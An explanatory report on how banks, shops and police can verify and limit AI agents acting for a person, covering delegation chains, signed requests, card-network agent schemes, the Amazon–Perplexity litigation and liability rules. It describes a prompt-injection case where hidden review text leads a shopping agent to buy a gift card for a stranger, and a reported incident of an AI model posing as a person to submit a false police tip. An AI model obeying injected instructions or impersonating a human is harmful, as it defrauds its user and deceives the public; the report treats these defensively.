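Researchers disagree about how much of the delegation chain a service should check. Under the token exchange standard, a token can list every agent that passed the authority along, but the service must base its decision on the user and the current agent, not on earlier agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the whole chain and would forbid any agent from passing on more permission than it has.

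Checking the whole chain seems better when money is involved. If the bank learned that criminals had taken over Ana's bill agent, it should refuse any request that came through that agent, even if the agent making the request is sound. But the bank would need to recognise every company in the chain and trust its records. A bank could avoid much of this work by requiring agents to get every narrower token from it. It would then know the whole chain and could cancel every token below the compromised agent.

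The rule against passing on extra permission also fails to cap total spending. Suppose the bill agent gives two other agents permission to spend 100 euros each. Neither has more permission than the bill agent, but together they can spend 200 euros. The bank has to count all their payments against Ana's original grant.

Delegation chains that cross several companies are harder to handle. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and delegation has a single step. It also reports that NIST's project treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a major obstacle, but in the February paper Booth and colleagues only ask how to handle delegation. At the IETF, the *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* would combine evidence of consent with delegation through several agents, but it was still in its first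 version in July 2026. Until a format exists, a bank can reasonably allow one further agent to read information but no further agent to make payments.

### When the model changes after the grant

Suppose Ana approves the agent in January, and in March the company that runs it switches it to a new AI model. The agent keeps its name and key, so the bank sees no change, although the new model may read bills differently or be easier to trick. The company could cause similar changes by rewriting the agent's instructions or giving it new tools.

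The bank could tie the grant to one exact version of an agent and ask Ana to approve each update. If she used six agents that each changed 20 times a year, she would get 120 requests. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, as some do when attackers flood them with login prompts.

Automatic software checks would help only in part. SPIRE can confirm which program is running, but that program may send requests to a model on another company's computers, which SPIRE doesn't check. A company could also report its model version to the bank, but the bank would have to trust the report.

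It makes more sense to tie Ana's grant to the company and the agent's key, and to record the reported version with each payment. If payments start going wrong in March, the bank can find every customer whose agent changed that month and suspend those grants. Ana would need to approve again only if the agent needed more authority or a different company took it over. The bank could require notice before a new model goes live in an agent that can move thousands of euros, but a 100-euro limit and a fixed payee protect Ana whichever model is running.

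### Whether Ana's assurance level passes to the agent

Providers can proof only people, so Ana's IAL2 does not pass to her agent. A token can accurately record that the agent acts for someone the bank proofed at IAL2, but a service that reads this as "an IAL2 agent" would wrongly assume the bank had proofed the agent.

Her login level doesn't pass to the agent either. In its volume on logging in, NIST warns services not to treat an access token as a sign that the subscriber is present, because the token may remain valid long after she has left. When the June payment arrives, the bank has evidence from three different times:

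| What the bank wants to know | Its evidence | When it got the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who Ana is | Identity proofing at IAL2 | When she opened the account |
| Whether she approved the grant | A passkey login at AAL2 | January |
| Whether her agent sent the request | A signature with the agent's key | Now |
| Whether she wants this payment | Only the terms of the grant | January |

A better key for the agent, such as the kind the FIDO Alliance is working on, would strengthen the third row but not the others. Because of the fourth row, the bank should keep the grant narrow and ask Ana again when a payment falls outside it. If her January bill is 118 euros because of the cold, the agent can ask the bank to contact her, and she can approve that payment with her passkey. She is more likely to read one request that winter than a request for every bill.

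Errors in proofing carry over to the agent. If an impostor opened the account in Ana's name, the impostor's agent has a valid grant, a valid key and a log that shows nothing wrong. When the bank discovers the fraud, it should cancel the login and every grant made from the account. It should also warn any other company that relied on those grants, because the agent can otherwise keep using a signed mandate after the bank closes the account.

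## Deciding whether to accept an agent's request

Ana's bank can check her agent's electricity payments against a grant the bank issued, but most organisations that receive the agent's requests have no such grant. Suppose she asks the agent to buy winter boots for up to 120 euros, and it orders them from an online shop that has never dealt with her. The shop has to work out whether software sent the order, who runs that software, and whether the purchase is within the limits Ana authorised. It then has to decide whether to ask her directly, and it needs to know who bears the loss if the order is wrong.

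Payment and identity firms call this *know your agent*, after know your customer (KYC). The KYC rules described earlier don't make it a legal duty, because they require firms to identify customers, not their software. Vendors use the phrase for anything from checking a signature to vetting the company behind an agent, so a buyer should ask what a vendor's service covers.

### Is it software, and whose?

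A web request normally carries a *user-agent string*, a line of text naming the program that sent it. Amazon requires agents to declare themselves there. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, which tracks the company's terms, agents must not mimic human behaviour and must answer truthfully if asked on a page whether they are human. Only honest agents will comply, because any program can put any text in the string.

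Signing requests makes an agent's name harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that an agent's operator publish a public key at a fixed address on its own website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and states where the public key is, and the shop fetches that key to check the signature. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that the signature is tied to a time, so nobody can capture a request and replay it later.

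A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key. It provides no evidence about Ana and very little about the operator's honesty, since a criminal can register a web address and publish a key in an afternoon. The shop therefore needs a list of operators it accepts. The operator must also protect the key, because if it put the same private key in every copy of a browser, someone could extract it and sign as that operator.

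The proposal is still a draft. Meunier and Major marked the June 2026 version as informational, but by August they were aiming for a full internet standard. Many agents won't sign their requests, so a shop can't treat an unsigned request as evidence that a human sent it.

### What the payment schemes prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a list of approved agents to these signatures. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop rebuilds the text that the agent signed and checks it with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that the shop also checks the agent against Visa's registry. The agent's request indicates whether it is for browsing or buying and whether the customer already has an account at the shop, and it can include payment data. Visa limited the protocol to its own network at launch in October 2025.

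Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* explains that the agent signs the customer and payment data with the same key as the request. Unless those data include something that another party has signed, the shop has only the agent's word that Ana is the customer. The shop could reasonably rely on that to greet her as a returning customer, but it would be unwise to open her saved addresses and cards without a login.

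Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent an "agentic token" that stands in for the card details and, according to Mastercard, allows controls on each transaction. A newer specification, Verifiable Intent, adds evidence from the cardholder. Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, describes a chain of authority from the card issuer to the user and then to the agent. Pico points out that, according to the specification, this chain proves the cardholder's authorisation but not that the agent can be trusted. Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, but the distinction is sound, because a cardholder's signature is not evidence of what the agent read after the cardholder signed.

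Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a similar problem. According to its website, payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted site. Under AP2, the user signs *mandates*. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* describes one mandate for the checkout and a linked one for the payment, each with an open and a closed form. An open mandate might allow any boots in size 39 for up to 120 euros by Friday, while a closed one fixes a particular basket and price. AP2's developers are moving work on the core specification to the FIDO Alliance, so these details may change.

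A post on Google's developer forum, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, goes too far in calling the mandates "non-repudiable" proof of what the user intended. A mandate has the same weakness as a mobile licence. It proves that Ana's key signed the terms, but not that she was holding the phone or had read the screen.

| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What the shop takes on trust |
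|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The operator's key signed this request | The operator's honesty, and everything about the person |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent on Visa's list sent the request, to browse or to buy | Visa's vetting, and the agent's account of who the customer is |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The cardholder's key authorised the agent on stated terms | That the cardholder was the one using the key, and that the agent chose well |
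| Google's AP2 | The user's key signed a basket, or conditions for one | The same, plus whatever links that key to a real person |

None of these steps involves checking a face or a licence. For card payments, the link to a real person depends on how the bank identified Ana, so an impostor whom the bank enrolled would pass every check in the table.

### Checking limits and asking the person again

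The shop can compare the order with the mandate line by line. Boots at 115 euros with 9 euros for delivery come to 124, so the shop should refuse the order or ask. It can't see what the agent has spent elsewhere, but the card issuer sees every payment and can keep the total.

Vague permission is harder to check. A mandate for "boots up to 120 euros" also covers children's boots, and an agency can't tell whether a mandate to "manage my benefits" covers changing the account that receives them. An agency should treat that change as unauthorized unless the mandate mentions it.

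The Paypers reports that Verifiable Intent should give shops enough information to decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation. Whether asking is worthwhile depends mostly on the share of orders that are fraudulent. Suppose a shop earns 10 euros on an honest 100-euro order, loses goods that cost it 90 euros on a fraudulent one, and loses 4 percent of honest customers when it asks them to confirm. Asking then costs an average of 40 cents per honest order. If asking stops every fraudulent order, it saves money once more than about one agent order in 225 is fraudulent.

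Order size cancels out of that calculation, because every amount is ten times larger on a 1,000-euro order. The shop would do better to ask about orders with a new delivery address or a basket of gift cards than about every order above a fixed price, unless its records show that fraudsters prefer large orders. It also has to ask Ana in a way her agent can't answer, such as through a passkey prompt on her phone.

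European payment law limits the shop's freedom to accept an agent's request. Under the EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, a customer who starts an electronic payment must normally pass *strong customer authentication*, which requires two independent factors of different kinds. For online payments, her approval must be tied to the exact amount and payee, and an agent can't get that approval while she is asleep.

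The authentication exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount each time, so it doesn't fit Ana's electricity bill. Her bank could let her add the electricity company to a list of trusted payees, or the company could collect the money itself under a mandate she authenticated once. For boots from an unfamiliar shop, a payment provider may skip authentication if it rates the payment as low risk, the amount is no more than 500 euros, and the provider's fraud rate stays low. Otherwise Ana has to approve the basket.

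### The customer's tool

Perplexity, an AI company, has argued that a customer's agent needs no identity of its own. In a November 2025 post that Definable AI republished as *Bullying is Not Innovation*, the company wrote that an assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and works only for its user. On this view, an agent is a more capable browser, and nobody asks a browser for credentials.

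Amazon had sued Perplexity that month over Comet, a browser with an optional agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its agents weren't welcome. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon accused Perplexity of configuring the agent not to identify itself. In March 2026, a district court barred the agent from customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms allowed agents only on the public parts of the site.

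On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the western states threw out that order. American anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) held that the agent is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. The judge drew on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) to describe how the software works. Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages like any browser. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

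The ruling is narrower than Perplexity's argument. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort law, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as the one gaining access. A court might therefore treat an agent that logs in from its maker's data centre differently. In an earlier case, the same court held a company liable for continuing to act through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

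Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Rijo (2026) had pointed out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that shops can still set rules for agents in their terms of service.

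*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on the evening of 20 September. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse keeps them in secure storage and can't see the passwords.

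The argument that an agent is just a tool holds for permission. If Ana may buy boots, she may use software to buy them, and the shop shouldn't demand that the software have its own right to buy. The argument is much weaker as a reason not to disclose that an agent is being used. A shop with 300 strange orders needs to know whether they all came through one agent whose maker can fix the problem, and a bank needs to tell an agent's login from a thief's.

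### An agent with a registered operator

Requiring every agent to have a registered identity and an accountable operator would meet those needs, and the Visa scheme partly does this. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep rival agents out. Perplexity accused it of wanting to show customers more adverts. Registration also favours large firms, since someone who writes an agent for their own use may not get onto a card network's list.

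In Europe, PSD2 already deals with the blocking problem for bank payments. A licensed company that starts payments from a customer's account must identify itself to the bank each time, and the bank may refuse it only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent company that starts payments from accounts at other banks may well need such a licence. Shops have no comparable duty to let agents in, so many agent makers will have good reason not to identify themselves.

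### Proof that some person stands behind it

Some services, such as a shop that gives one free sample per household or a forum that wants to keep out floods of fake accounts, mainly need to know that they aren't dealing with the same person repeatedly. They don't need to know who that person is. "Personhood Credentials" (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one.

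The proposal requires the issuer to limit how many credentials each person gets, ideally to one. It also requires that each website see a different pseudonym for the same person, so that websites can't link their records even if they cooperate with the issuer. If Ana lent her credential to an agent, a website would still count them as one person.

If 50 people run 20 agents each to claim 1,000 free samples, the credential limits them to 50 samples instead of all of them. The scheme doesn't depend on recognising fakes, but an issuer that enrolled people by remote selfie would bring back all the problems of remote proofing.

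World ID, the best-known deployment, uses a device that scans a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. This avoids relying on the applicant's own camera, but regulators have objected to the collection of such sensitive data. Spain ordered a temporary halt in 2024, and Bavaria's data protection authority later ordered changes to how the operator deletes data.

Adler and colleagues accept that people can sell or lend their credentials. If a free sample is worth 30 euros and students will rent out their credentials for 5, the gang will rent them. The limit still raises the gang's costs, but the credential is designed to hide who was responsible. When someone buys boots with a card, knowing that a unique person is involved isn't enough for the shop, and the bank needs to know that the person is Ana.

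### When the agent is hijacked

Prompt injection can reach Ana's agent through the shop's own page. Suppose a review there contains hidden instructions for agents to add a 50-euro gift card and send the code to a stranger. Ana's agent reads them and complies. The signature is valid, the agent is on the approved list, and the total is below 120 euros.

If the agent is simply Ana's tool, the order counts as hers, which seems harsh because she neither wrote nor saw the instruction. A personhood credential doesn't help, because there is a real person behind the agent. Registration helps only after the first few victims, when the shop or the card network can trace the bad orders to one operator and suspend it.

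As with the electricity bill, a narrow grant does more to limit the damage, since a mandate for size 39 boots doesn't cover a gift card. Ana might also notice a gift card if she had to approve the basket. The shop can also remove hidden text from its reviews, which no other party can do.

### A false tip to the police

An Anthropic model misled the Philadelphia police without any attacker being involved. On 18 July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model posed as a person who might have information and submitted a false tip.

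The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic didn't notify the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it.

On the tool view, Anthropic was responsible for the false tip because it was the user. But the police had no way to know that in July. If the request had carried Anthropic's signature, they could have seen that day where it came from and complained. This would have required the model to sign requests in internal tests as well as in products, which is a good reason to build signing into the software that controls an agent's browser instead of leaving it to each team.

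The police can't require identification with every tip, because frightened witnesses need to stay anonymous. A personhood credential suits this case unusually well, since a witness could prove that she is a real person without giving her name. But requiring the credential would shut out witnesses who don't have one. Losing one true tip about a murder may be worse than reading a hundred false ones, so the police would do better to accept every tip and use the credential to decide which to read first.

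### Who pays when it goes wrong

Suppose the agent orders the boots in size 49 by mistake. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets Ana's software and the shop's website form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The act sometimes lets her cancel an order if she made a mistake while dealing with the shop's software, but it doesn't give her that right when her own agent made the mistake. In the EU she could send the boots back, because consumers there can return most goods bought online within 14 days.

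If the agent orders 200 pairs, the shop should suspect a mistake. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 covers this case. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, but the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

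Under payment law, Ana's liability depends on whether she authorised the payment. In the United States, she is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit card use. For debit cards and bank transfers, her liability depends on how quickly she reports the problem, and can be unlimited if she ignores her statements for long enough. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the means of access to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop them. These rules assume that the other party is a person or an organisation, so they don't settle who made the payment when it was software that she set up herself. A customer who shared her password with an agent is in a weaker position than one whose bank issued the agent a limited token, because the bank's records show the token's limits.

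In the EU, a bank must normally refund unauthorised payments. If it didn't require strong customer authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that lets agents pay without asking her therefore takes on the risk of payments that exceed the permission she gave the agent. Whether payments within that permission count as authorised depends largely on how her contract with the bank defines consent. If the shop collects the money, she can also claim a refund within eight weeks when the authorisation left the amount open and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. PSD2 still sets these rules in late 2026, although EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement in November 2025.

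Ana may find it hard to recover her money from the company that made the agent. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a payment that went to the wrong person. She would have to rely on her contract with the company or on national law.

KYC rules don't divide the loss either, and the bank's duties under them are the same whether Ana or her software gives the instructions.

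The card network's rules decide whether the shop or the card issuer bears the loss from a disputed payment, and the outcome often depends on the evidence. Mastercard presents Verifiable Intent as a way to make a consumer's authorisation explicit and checkable. A shop that keeps the signed request, the mandate and the final basket can show what it relied on when it shipped the boots. If it kept only an order form, it will usually bear the loss, as with any disputed online card payment that the customer didn't authenticate.
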